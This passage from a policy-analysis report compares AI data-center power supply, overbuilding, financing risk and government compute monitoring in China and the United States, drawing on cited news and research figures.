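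The official rate is much lower, just under the 10 percent limit, which the government recently raised from 5 percent. Qin and Shearer work for groups that promote clean energy, and their total includes an estimate of unreported waste. But Logan also notes that analysts believe the true figure is well above the official one. Either way, a lot of power goes unused, much of it where planners want data centers. Over the year to June, curtailment was roughly 15 to 30 percent in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Gansu and Ningxia, compared with less than 3 percent in Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Anhui.

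The way China pays for coal power adds to the waste. In 2026, coal plants are expected to sell 60 to 70 percent of the previous year's output under annual contracts, so they have a claim on much of the demand before anyone knows how windy a day will be. Coal plants also cannot run below a minimum output, and restarting one is expensive, so operators often keep them running at that minimum. This leaves less room on the grid for wind and solar.

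China's older solution was to send western power east over ultra-high-voltage lines, which typically carry about 8 gigawatts each over more than 1,000 kilometers. Moving the computing west instead can avoid some new lines, and Qu and colleagues calculate that sending data uses far less energy than a power line would lose in transmission. This is a stronger argument for "East Data, West Computing" than cheap electricity.

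### Direct green power and its limits

China's energy plan of June 2026 adds a mechanism called "green direct connection", which Damien Ma notes was absent from the previous plan. A wind or solar farm supplies a data center over a dedicated line instead of selling all its output through the public grid. The farm gets a customer that needs power all day, and the data center can show where its green electricity comes from. At the Horinger cluster in Inner Mongolia, the state company Huadian has a wind, solar and storage station in a demonstration project for supplying data centers.

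Direct supply works well for part of a data center's needs. Suppose a 1-gigawatt site runs at 80 percent load, and the wind and solar farms supplying it average 25 percent of their capacity. The site would need 3.2 gigawatts of wind and solar to match its annual use. The 10 gigawatts of potential around Ulanqab's main data park would cover about three such sites, which would still need another supply on calm nights.

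That supply could come from batteries, but for now it comes mostly from coal. The energy plan calls for 300 gigawatts of "new energy storage", which includes batteries, by 2030. China added only 17 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, 26 percent less than a year earlier. Over the same six months it opened 30 gigawatts of coal plants and retired 2.7. Coal plants produced just under half of the country's electricity while running at only about 46 percent of capacity, so they have plenty of room to supply data centers at night. bne IntelliNews' *China’s clean-energy boom runs into the limits of its power grid* also describes coal as necessary for reliability. A data center that depends on this backup can have reliable power, but that power will be less green than its contracts suggest.

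Provincial governments are the other obstacle, because they approve coal plants and want to keep them busy. Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Anhui have added about 60 gigawatts of coal since 2022, which reduces their need to import wind power from the west. Down To Earth's *China's increased capacity payments* also attributes new coal plants to provincial planning more than to any national shortage. Before the summer of 2026, officials said provinces with tight supply would draw up emergency plans, Yicai Global reported, even though the country as a whole had a surplus. A developer near Shanghai can't use spare capacity in Gansu unless there is a transmission line to carry the power and a province willing to buy it.

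### How American developers get around the wait

About a third of planned American data centers would generate power on site, mostly from gas, according to Cleanview research cited in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Gas can supply power day and night, but it usually requires a pipeline and an air permit, and the site still needs spare generators in case one fails. Morgan Stanley also favors fuel cells, sites next to operating nuclear plants, and former Bitcoin mines, which already have a grid connection.

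Batteries are quicker to install, but they only store power. A site that draws 800 megawatts would need 3.2 gigawatt-hours of batteries to run for four hours. That could cover the evening peak on a hot day, which may be enough to persuade a utility to connect the site sooner. It would not help much in a week-long cold spell.

Data centers can also agree to use less power when electricity is in short supply. Utility Dive reported that FERC has approved a "non-firm" service for large users in the territory of SPP, a grid operator in the central United States. Customers on this service accept that the operator may cut their supply when the grid is full. In an emergency, grid operators can ask the Energy Department for authority to make data centers switch to their backup generators. Most sites already have these generators, but neighbors would be exposed to diesel fumes.

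Reopening old power plants is a smaller option. In 2024 Constellation agreed to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and sell its output to Microsoft. The reactor would produce about 835 megawatts, enough for roughly one very large campus, and few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. The Energy Department has also ordered some coal plants to stay open, and it told a court that the emergencies behind such orders need not be imminent, according to Utility Dive's *Reliability*. Keeping an old plant open helps the grid's reserve margin, but a new data center still needs a substation.

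Irish (2026) compares six such options in *The grid will fall short of AI's power needs* and concludes that none is fast, firm and large enough alone. Irish runs a nuclear company, which stands to gain from the search for new sources of power, but the conclusion fits the evidence.

Most of these options also need equipment that takes years to arrive, such as gas turbines and the transformers that change the voltage between the grid and the site. The Information reports that GE Vernova, a leading turbine maker, has been able to raise its prices, and that cooling equipment has also been late. The United States imports most of its large transformers, many from Mexico and South Korea but some from China, so tariffs or a trade dispute can make the wait longer. Chinese developers are less exposed to these delays because China makes transformers in large numbers.

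### Is cheap power worth more than prompt power?

ChinaTalk argues that electricity barely affects the cost of AI. It puts the average industrial price at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States and 6 cents in China. A 1-gigawatt site running at 80 percent load uses about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year (1 million kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.8), so its electricity would cost about $210 million a year more in the United States than in China.

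In Epoch AI's cost model, the servers and networking for a gigawatt of IT power cost $26 billion. If a company writes them off evenly over five years, they lose about $430 million in value every month, even if they are sitting idle waiting for power. One month of delay therefore costs about as much as two years of paying the higher American electricity price. Over the full five years, the price gap adds up to $1.05 billion, which is less than the cost of two and a half months of delay.

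ChinaTalk is therefore right that cheap power matters little. China's price advantage may even disappear once chip efficiency is included. Huawei's Horinger campus needs about 2.5 times as much power as xAI's Colossus 2 for the same peak computing speed. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each unit of computing at Horinger would cost as much as it would at Colossus 2 at 15 cents. Even at 5 cents, Xinhua's figure for green power in Inner Mongolia, the equivalent is 12.5 cents, well above the average American electricity price.

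The usual reply is that data centers need reliable access to power more than they need cheap power. Sina Finance's *"The narrative of power" has been overturned?* (2026) made this point about a chart that put electricity at 5 percent of a data center's cost, arguing that electricity is basic infrastructure and the real danger is a shortage or interruption. A ChinaTalk reader similarly defended "East Data, West Computing" as a way to move data centers out of cities where they compete for electricity and water. ChinaTalk partly agrees, calling American electricity constraints "worrying" and warning that some places may run out of power for more data centers.

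The reply is right, but the $430 million a month applies only when the delay is unexpected. A company that knows its site will be late can postpone the chips or install them elsewhere. It then loses the revenue the site would have earned and may fall behind competitors, a loss that is harder to estimate. If chips do sit idle, the cost is closer to $500 million a month once it includes the return investors expect on their money.

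These sums explain why American developers accept expensive ways of getting power. In Qu and colleagues' model, data centers that generate their own power cost a worldwide average of $17.70 per watt to build, compared with $9.60 if the work moves to places with more room. The difference is about $8 billion per gigawatt, as much as leaving the chips idle for 19 months, so on-site power can be worth the money where a grid connection would take five years. Flexible service is much cheaper. A site that shut down for 1 percent of the year, or about 88 hours, would waste roughly $85 million of its $8.5 billion annual cost, about as much as a six-day delay.

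Prompt power is worth less to China for now, because its companies have too few chips to use much of it.

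## Which country is overbuilding, and who pays?

China has built too many small data centers with chips that few customers want, while most of the excess in the United States is planned but not built. Chinese local governments and small operators are already losing money. American companies fill almost every data center they finish, but their spending has outgrown their cash flow. If AI earns less than they expect, their shareholders and lenders would bear most of the loss.

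"Overbuilding" can refer to four problems. Racks can stand empty (low occupancy). Installed chips can sit mostly idle (low utilization). Utilities can build power plants and lines for data centers that never open. Developers can announce or request power for projects they never build.

Idle chips are the most expensive of these for a data center's owner, because computing equipment makes up most of the cost and loses value much faster than the building does. A paper project costs its developer little more than a land option and some fees.

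### How much of China's capacity is idle?

Irene and Nick cite a case from *Science and Technology Daily*, a state-run newspaper. A western city built an AI data center more than 20 kilometers outside town for the cheap land and clean energy. Less than half of its rack space held equipment, and the installed servers ran at under 30 percent of capacity, so less than 15 percent of the planned computing was in use. The center cost more than 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year to run. The newspaper counted nearly 150 AI data-center projects in operation in late 2024, and almost 400 more under construction or in planning.

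Reuters reported similar problems in July 2025 (Malay Mail, 2025). Four sources put utilization at around 20 to 30 percent. There had been more than 100 cancellations in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

In 2025, Asia Times published a more alarming claim, that up to 80 percent of the new capacity sits idle, and JPMorgan repeated a version of it in 2026. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) objects that JPMorgan's version mixes AI data centers with ordinary ones. It also distinguishes five things that people call utilization: whether racks hold equipment, whether the equipment is switched on, how hard the chips work, how much of a training run's computing is lost to delays and crashes, and how much capacity customers pay for.

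These distinctions matter for the most common utilization figure, about 30 percent. According to *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), an essay on the business site Huxiu, Tencent Cloud manager Zhang Jin explained the figure at a 2026 conference. He said Chinese AI chips carry on average about half the load they could and work at about 60 percent of their rated efficiency (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). Chips rarely reach their rated speed even in well-run data centers, so the essay's headline figure of 70 percent waste is too high. On Zhang's numbers, the idle share is closer to half.

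CAICT, the state research institute, measured chip-hours instead. AI data centers offered about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). But only about 434,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion chip-hours. China's official total for mid-2025 was equivalent to nearly 800,000 H100s, and most Chinese chips are slower than an H100, so the country must have had far more chips than that. CAICT's figure probably leaves out many of them, perhaps including those Alibaba and ByteDance run for themselves. That would help explain why Alibaba's chief executive told investors that almost no card in its cloud servers was idle.

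Guo, an academic in Shanghai, finds in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (2026) that data centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips are nearly full, while most of those with lesser-known brands are idle. Among centers with around a thousand chips, the best reach 60 to 85 percent utilization, but most of those that are state-owned or in western China reach only 25 to 45 percent.

Guo puts server utilization at 25 to 40 percent even in clusters of ten thousand chips or more, although over 70 percent of their rack space is in use. This figure is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's claim, unless it counts slow chips as well as idle ones, as Zhang's does.

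Many of the empty racks are in buildings that AI companies would not want. The Chinese industry grew up serving many small customers, which left it with both high vacancy and a shortage of AI capacity, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). AI racks need far more power than ordinary ones. In Zhongwei, new server halls are about 7.5 meters high instead of 5, partly to fit the extra cabling, according to Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026). An older data center with half its racks empty may therefore have almost no room for AI.

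### Why officials built them, and how the NDRC responded

Local officials expected the projects to help their careers, and they also expected government bodies and state-owned companies to buy the computing power. According to Huxiu, their superiors judged them on investment, number of racks and theoretical computing speed, whereas a company that rents chips cares about price and use. *Economic Daily* (2026) reports that many projects went ahead without a clear customer, and that their owners later found local companies needed much less computing power than planned. The boom also reached small places, including a county in Shandong that planned a computing center worth 1.5 billion yuan.

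Many inland centers were meant for training, but demand shifted towards inference after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. According to TechSpot, a new center in Zhengzhou struggled to find users even though it gave local companies free computing vouchers.

The NDRC, the central planning agency, had already tried to discourage building in half-empty cities. The 2024 action plan set a national occupancy target of 60 percent for the end of 2025. In early 2025 the NDRC began a nationwide assessment, tightened its review of projects planned after March 20, and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. It also wanted new projects to have a purchase agreement and a minimum utilization rate, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. By November 2025 it planned to merge or retire small, inefficient facilities, China Energy News (2025) reported.

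These curbs came too late to prevent much of the glut. Reuters reviewed procurement documents and found 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in 2024, ten times the 2023 figure, and another 12.4 billion in roughly the first half of 2025. Most of the 2025 money went to Xinjiang, which is not one of the eight hubs.

By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI data centers in operation and nearly 400 more under construction or planned, according to National Data Administration figures in Huxiu. If this count uses the same definition as the late-2024 count, about 350 centers opened in 18 months, almost as many as were under construction or planned in late 2024. The cancellations would then have removed only a modest share of the plans. But the definition may have changed, and since both counts give "nearly 400" for centers under construction or planned, someone may have reused the old number.

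### Can China sell the spare computing?

MIIT, the industry ministry, is working with the three state telecom companies on a national platform to sell surplus computing. A customer would specify how much computing and network capacity a job needs, and the platform would find a data center with room, send the data there and run the job. *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (Gong, 2025) reports that MIIT wanted common standards and identifiers for linking computing systems by 2026. Public computing is to be connected nationwide by 2028. By October 2026, 578 pools of computing across all 31 provincial-level regions had joined, according to Guo.

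It's much harder to make the pools interchangeable, because programs for Nvidia's chips usually rely on its CUDA software, while Huawei's chips use its own system, CANN. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* suggests that the platform may have to let customers choose their hardware, which would help fill Nvidia-based centers more than Huawei-based ones. That concern was reasonable in 2025, but by late 2026 Huawei's chips had plenty of customers, so the main problem now is the smaller chip brands, which have the least software.

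The platform also can't combine unused capacity from many cities into one large training cluster. CAICT estimates that training a new foundation model takes a cluster of ten thousand high-end chips. Smaller centers can still adapt existing models and run inference.

Network delay, which Chinese commentators often blame, is too short to matter for most AI work, even at the up to 100 milliseconds that Guo reports from some regions to Shanghai. Line capacity is a more general constraint. Xinwen Lianbo, the state broadcaster's evening news program, acknowledged in June 2026 that fiber between east and west was struggling to keep up with the growth in computing.

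There are commercial obstacles too. The data centers have different owners, who lack a trusted way to measure the work and settle the bill. Some centers may gain more from better staff than from a national platform. *Economic Daily* describes projects where utilization rose above 80 percent after the equipment supplier's engineers tuned the system.

### Has the AI boom used up the surplus?

Chinese demand for AI has grown sharply. Models in China processed about 100 billion tokens (small units of text or other data) a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026. Computing rentals rose 62 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to a Tencent manager in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). China Mobile's revenue from AI computing more than doubled in the first half of 2026. Guo reports that some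 high-end chips, after five years of depreciation, are again worth 70 percent of their original price.

Articles from October and November 2026 still give national utilization as 36.8 percent, but that is CAICT's figure for 2025, so it can't show how much of the surplus the 2026 boom absorbed.

The other evidence suggests that the boom has put most of the good chips to use but left many of the weaker ones idle. In September 2026 Huxiu described a western site with a new hall for 100,000 Chinese chips, where less than 20 percent of the rack space was in use. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes the underuse of weaker chips to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between buyers and sellers. Location also plays a part, since the west has 33 percent of China's AI computing but only 11 percent of demand, by Guo's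 figures.

The surplus is also too small to end China's chip shortage. The unused 2.4 billion chip-hours in CAICT's data equal about 274,000 chips running all year. Even if every one were as fast as an H100, they would replace only about a quarter of the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### American requests for power that nobody will use

American data centers are much fuller than China's. Guo puts the expected vacancy rate in North America at 1 percent, and tenants have already leased 95 percent of the capacity under construction. Guo contrasts this with China's 36.8 percent utilization rate, but that rate measures how much the chips are used, and a company could rent a whole building and leave its chips half idle. Sinnet, a listed Chinese data-center company, is a fairer comparison. About 60 percent of its rack space is in use, so the gap is still large.

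The American excess is mainly in requests for grid connections. A developer that wants 500 megawatts might ask four utilities for it and build wherever power is available first. The four utilities then have 2 gigawatts of requests for one 500-megawatt project. Landowners and inexperienced developers add requests for projects that have no financing or equipment orders.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reported in June 2026 that requests nationwide had passed 1,000 gigawatts, up from about half that in December 2025. Everlyn and colleagues expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2026, so the requests come to about 18 times that capacity. One developer, Energy Abundance, announced a 5-gigawatt "Data City" with 300 megawatts due in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no sign of construction in satellite images, and the company's website had little on it except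 a contact button.

The problem is easiest to see in Texas, where the main grid operator had requests for more than 410 gigawatts in April 2026, nearly five times its record peak demand of about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 gigawatts as "phantom" data-center demand.

Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires large electricity users to prove they control their site and pay at least $100,000 for a grid study. Knuhtsen and colleagues think it has slowed speculative requests, but total requests still rose to more than 474 gigawatts by August. The minimum fee is trivial for a one-gigawatt project that will cost tens of billions of dollars. Requiring site control probably deters speculation more, because a developer who applies in four places has to secure land in all four.

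Other states and utilities rely more on minimum-payment tariffs, which discourage developers from contracting for power they won't use but do less to discourage them from requesting it in the first place.

China also has projects that exist only as plans. Everlyn and colleagues count 24 gigawatts of existing Chinese capacity, about 20 gigawatts of projects with dates and another 30 gigawatts of announced projects, so planned capacity is about twice existing capacity. The American ratio of 18 is not directly comparable because it is based on requests to utilities, which include duplicates.

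### Is American AI spending a bubble?

In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Spending was growing by about 70 percent a year and cash flow by 23 percent, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. It may have done so slightly earlier, since Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossover to the second quarter, which is within the range Epoch AI gets when it varies the starting date of its trend.

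The five companies are in very different positions. Based on Epoch AI's trends, Oracle had already crossed over, Amazon was about to, and Microsoft would not until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier. The companies have started to raise money from outside sources. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds, and FactSet (2026) notes a growing use of large leases.

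Chinese technology companies are under similar pressure. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all had negative free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, when their capital spending totaled $20 billion, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

The main argument for calling this a bubble is that revenue is low relative to spending. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, estimates that direct AI revenue covers only about 15 percent of AI capital spending. Dubach also cites a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needs $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its infrastructure, against the $50 billion to $100 billion it earns. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability is also falling quickly, so today's chips could lose their value before companies finish paying for them.

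The 15 percent figure makes the gap look worse than it is. This year's revenue comes largely from data centers that companies built when they were spending much less, and this year's spending will bring in revenue for several years. The recovery in the price of old chips is also evidence that they don't lose value quickly, but it is weak evidence about the United States because export controls make good chips scarcer in China.

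All five companies are profitable, as defenders of the spending also point out, but their profits don't yet reflect most of the recent spending because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over its expected life. Writing off the $730 billion of capital spending expected in 2026 evenly over five years would reduce profits by about $146 billion a year. The 95 percent pre-leasing rate is stronger evidence of demand, although the value of those leases depends on the tenants' ability to pay.

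Epoch AI's August 2026 study of Anthropic's buildout suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more AI compute. That makes a sudden halt in construction less likely in the near term, but it doesn't rule out overbuilding, because investors also supply plenty of money during a bubble.

Building data centers that have tenants before they open is probably better described as a very large bet that AI revenue will keep growing fast than as a bubble. The bet could fail even if few buildings sit empty, if customers use the computing but pay less for it than it cost to provide.

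### Who bears the losses?

| Excess | Who pays in China | Who pays in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Empty racks | Local governments, state-owned platforms and small operators | Developers, their lenders and tenants with long leases |
| Idle chips | The same owners, and shareholders of listed rental companies | Technology shareholders, and lenders to the weaker companies |
| Unused power plants and lines | State power companies, and possibly their customers or taxpayers | Electricity customers, unless contracts make the data center pay |
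| Paper projects | Local governments that planned around them | Utilities and other developers in the queue |

In China the losses have already begun. Sinnet lost about 759 million yuan ($112 million) in 2025, the year it added a record 26,000 racks. The state telecom companies are profitable overall, so Guo attributes most of the idle capacity to local state-owned platforms, small centers and traditional data-center companies. A center that loses tens of millions of yuan a year leaves a poor city with less money for other public spending.

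Local governments may also pay to attract customers to the data centers they built. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, budgets 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for computing vouchers, and has created a 3 billion yuan industry fund, according to Lian (2026). *Economic Daily* prefers vouchers to construction subsidies because vouchers at least let users decide which centers get the money.

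American shareholders mostly chose to take the risk, and the largest technology companies could absorb a heavy loss. Oracle is the exception among the five because it lacks the others' large cash reserves, so its lenders are more exposed than Microsoft's.

A utility that builds a power plant for one data center normally recovers the cost through its rates. Other customers, who did not choose the risk, could end up paying part of that cost, as could happen with Meta's project in Louisiana. Tariffs that require a minimum payment from the data center reduce this risk while its owner is solvent. If the owner is a subsidiary with few assets, the utility also needs a guarantee from the parent company or a large deposit.

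China has much more excess generating capacity than the United States, but it built most of that capacity for reasons other than AI. Its grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) from 2026 to 2030, about 40 percent more than in the previous five years, according to Everlyn and colleagues. If some expected data centers never open, other growing demand will probably use many of the new lines. An American utility that builds for a single gigawatt-scale customer has fewer other uses for what it builds.

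### Which mistakes does each system correct quickly?

In the United States, most phantom projects never get the money to build, because banks and investors usually want to see a tenant, a site and a source of power first. The NDRC's demand for purchase agreements would require a similar test in China. The test matters more there, because local governments have been willing to build before looking for customers.

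American investors are slower to correct a mistake they all share. If they overestimate the growth of AI revenue, each company still has reason to keep building to avoid falling behind the others. The correction could come suddenly, when lenders change their minds. Building unneeded power plants is the mistake that takes longest to correct, since customers may pay for the plants for decades.

China's central government can restrict a whole category of projects at once, as it did with small local computing projects in 2025. It has more trouble closing existing centers, because a local government that shuts a half-empty one has to admit that it wasted the investment. If the center stays open, the local government can report a smaller loss each year and hope that customers arrive.

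## Do the two governments know where their AI compute is?

China's government has a rough national count of the country's AI compute, which depends heavily on what companies report. No American agency is known to have a similar count. Federal, state and local bodies in the United States each record some information about data centers, but mostly about electricity, buildings and emissions rather than chips. Neither government seems to know much about what the chips are used for.

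### How China counts its compute

MIIT, the industry ministry, runs a national register of computing centers. In January 2025 Shanghai's economy and informatization commission told local companies to register every center with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each (*上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). That threshold of 250 kilowatts is very low for AI. It would power about 120 H100e at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus, or 290 at that of xAI's Colossus 2.

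Three months later the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration held a fuller national census. Under the Shanghai commission's April 2025 notice, telecom, cloud and data-center companies had to report sites that were built, under construction or planned as of March 31. For each site, they had to give the investment, computing capacity, rack occupancy, number of chips, share of Chinese-made chips, PUE and share of green power. The commission wanted two stamped paper copies and a USB stick by April 22. It held companies responsible for the accuracy of their figures and said it would punish anyone who leaked the data.

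The census may also explain the jump in China's official statistics. The first of the much higher totals, 748 EFLOPS, was for the end of March 2025, the same date as the census. The government may have changed how it counted, and may also have found centers it had missed.

Since then, officials have been trying to collect the data automatically. Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, has a test platform that shows the capacity, workload and utilization of computing centers in real time, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). The platform covers the ten official clusters and some places outside the hubs. MIIT is building what seems to be a separate system on its own platform. In January 2026, it aimed to have automated monitoring in all 31 provincial-level regions and at key computing companies by the end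 of the year, Huanqiu reported.

The Pengcheng system covered 1.37 million petaflops (1,370 EFLOPS) in June 2026, or about 72 percent of China's AI compute. That implies a national total of about 1,900 EFLOPS, close to the 1,882 that a vice minister gave for the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The match does not independently confirm the official total, because CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, had already reported the same capacity and percentage in April, as a share of the official total for March. The national total had risen to 2,185 EFLOPS by the end of June, so the system's share would have fallen to 63 percent if it had added nothing by then.

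The 28 percent of national capacity outside the system in March came to about 510 EFLOPS, more than six times Horinger's capacity in August. The eight hubs have over 80 percent of national capacity and the system covers only 72 percent, so at least 8 percent of the national total is in a hub but outside the system. This is consistent with the system's focus on the much smaller clusters.

In September 2026 MIIT announced that China had achieved "integrated, coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide", according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The article gives no coverage figure or method. A week later Xinhua described a national computing platform as still "steadily connecting" platforms across the 31 regions. MIIT probably meant that every region had joined its system. That would be some progress from the 72 percent, but it wouldn't mean that officials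 can see every data center.

### How many chips is 2,185 EFLOPS?

Xinhua reports that the ministry's figure uses 16-bit precision. One EFLOPS at that precision takes about 1,010 H100s, so China's AI compute in June 2026 was equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s. If the figure used 8-bit precision instead, the equivalent would be 1.1 million. It is still unclear whether the ministry uses chip speeds with sparsity. If it did so for every chip, the total would also fall to 1.1 million, but that is the extreme case because not every manufacturer advertises them.

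Chip production suggests that 2.2 million H100 equivalents is too high. The official total was 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, according to Gu's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (2025), and it rose by almost 1,400 EFLOPS over the next year, the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s. More than half of the increase came in the second half of 2025, when the total doubled to 1,590 EFLOPS, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make chips equivalent to only 880,000 H100s in all of 2026, and Huawei made fewer chips in 2025. Other Chinese manufacturers and foreign chips, legal or smuggled, could fill part of the gap. The rest may come from older centers that registered late, from sparsity or from exaggeration.

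In April 2026 some headlines suggested that China had 6,000 times more computing power than anyone had thought. One such article, from the *South China Morning Post* and carried by *The Star*, divided MIIT's 1,882 EFLOPS by about 0.3 EFLOPS, the combined speed of the Chinese machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers.

The two figures are not directly comparable, as the article acknowledges. MIIT adds up China's AI computing capacity at 16-bit precision. The Top500 ranks individual supercomputers by their measured speed on 64-bit calculations, and includes only those whose owners submit results. Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their most advanced machines. The article also converts MIIT's total to 120–230 EFLOPS, which would cut the ratio from 6,000 to between 400 and 700.

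Most of the remaining gap comes from comparing a whole country's data centers with a short list of supercomputers. By the original method, Colossus 2 alone would have about 800 times the computing power of El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the list. The comparison therefore isn't evidence of a secret stock of Chinese chips, especially since the larger number came from the Chinese government.

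### What the Chinese total misses or inflates

The monitoring probably misses some of the clusters that companies keep for their own use. MIIT's 2025 plan for linking computing centers, *算力互联互通行动计划*, covers "public" computing resources, which probably means capacity that outsiders can rent. In 2026 Shanghai's data bureau invited suppliers to join the city's monitoring and scheduling platform, and those that joined had to report the type and amount of their computing. A company that trains its own models has little reason to join. The 2025 census was compulsory, so it should have counted more of these clusters, but a census goes out of date quickly when the total nearly triples in a year.

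It's unclear whether the total includes military computing. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), the best evidence on military links, identified 207 AI data centers, some of them only announced. Of 856 organizations involved in building China's AI data centers, at least 88 had documented ties to the military, the defense industry or organizations under American sanctions. Sanctions cover many commercial companies, so this is not a count of military users. But the ties suggest that some military work runs in ordinary data centers, which the civilian register would count without identifying the work as military. Facilities inside military bases are more likely to be missing from the register.

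Smuggled chips are a different problem because their owners may not want to report them, even if the Chinese government wants to know about them. Buying them breaks American law, and a leaked census return could expose the supplier. Data centers with government support must also use Chinese chips, so their owners have reason to understate how many foreign ones they have. The census's secrecy rules reduce the risk of a leak but not the incentive to underreport foreign chips.

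The total measures capacity, so it also includes idle chips. MIIT put the utilization of all computing facilities at 71.4 percent in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). That is nearly twice the 36.8 percent that CAICT measured for AI chips in 2025. But MIIT's rate also covers ordinary data centers and comes without a definition, so we can't use it to tell how much AI compute is in use.

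Local officials have reason to report high numbers because their cities compete for investment. Hohhot, for example, promotes its 125,000 petaflops of capacity and its first place in a national ranking for green computing, according to Lian. This doesn't mean that Hohhot's figures are false. Owners of half-empty centers also have a reason to overstate how much their centers are used, because the NDRC is trying to close inefficient ones.

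Electricity use is only a loose check on these reports at the national level. China's computing facilities used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to *China Electronics News* (中国电子报, 2026), an average of about 19 gigawatts. At Horinger's efficiency and a PUE of 1.3, the 1,590 EFLOPS that China reported for the end of 2025 would need only about 4.4 gigawatts at full load. Officials could overstate AI capacity by half without the electricity total looking wrong.

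Checking claimed chip counts against power use works better for a single site. *China Electronics News* reports that MIIT has told provinces to inspect the energy use of all companies with computing facilities during 2026 and 2027. Shanghai's inspection plan, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展 2026 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), includes facilities with more than 800 standard racks, or 2 megawatts. The inspectors are looking for wasted energy, not counting chips, but they could still notice if a center that claims 10,000 chips draws only enough power for 1,000.

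### No national count in the United States

American companies own most of the AI compute in the United States and measure it in different ways, and the government publishes no national total. Intelligence agencies may have their own estimates. Researchers who need a list of sites must compile their own. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) compiled data on 403 large facilities and found that they used at least 2.1 percent of the country's electricity.

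The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics office, is the agency closest to a national count, but it only began in March 2026, when it launched voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington State, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies in those places and asked each to report on at least one data center, so a company with 20 sites could meet the request by reporting only its smallest. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the pilots covered only a fraction of American data centers.

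In an April letter, EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Warren that the results would not be official statistics. He said a second round would cover at least three more states before a mandatory national survey. Abbey had reason to go slowly, because EIA used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners in 2024 and halted the survey after two companies sued, as Kearney reported for Reuters.

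On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed an annual survey of every data center with at least 1 megawatt of IT power. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about nine hours, and plans to begin in 2027. The proposal doesn't specify whether companies would have to respond. If responses were mandatory, EIA would have the first federal list of data centers and their electricity use.

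A list like that would still be a poor measure of AI compute. The proposal mentions energy use and related characteristics of the building and its operation, but doesn't list detailed questions. The pilots included some questions about servers, so the final survey might too. EIA could not tell a gigawatt of old servers from a gigawatt of new ones without knowing the number and model of the chips. A confidentiality law would also restrict the companies' answers to statistical purposes, so EIA could publish totals but could not give a regulator the address of a site.

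Other federal bodies want to know about large electricity users for the sake of the grid. FERC has approved a plan for utilities to register users of 50 megawatts or more on the PJM grid, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. It also reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 that would add computing sites to EIA's regular survey of utilities. A 50-megawatt threshold would cover every frontier campus but could miss sites with around 40,000 H100e, assuming Colossus 2's efficiency and a PUE of 1.4.

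### Permits, filings and confidentiality agreements

The remaining American records were designed for other purposes, and each covers only part of what a count would need.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Utility contracts and bills | Location and electricity | Chips and their users |
| Requests for power | Where developers may want to build | Whether they will build |
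| Air permits | Turbines and backup generators | Chips, and equipment that runs without a permit |
| Export licenses | Chips bound for certain countries | Chips that stay in the United States |
| Securities filings | Company-wide spending and major leases | Most individual sites, and many private companies |
| State AI laws | Safety policies and serious incidents | Chips and sites |

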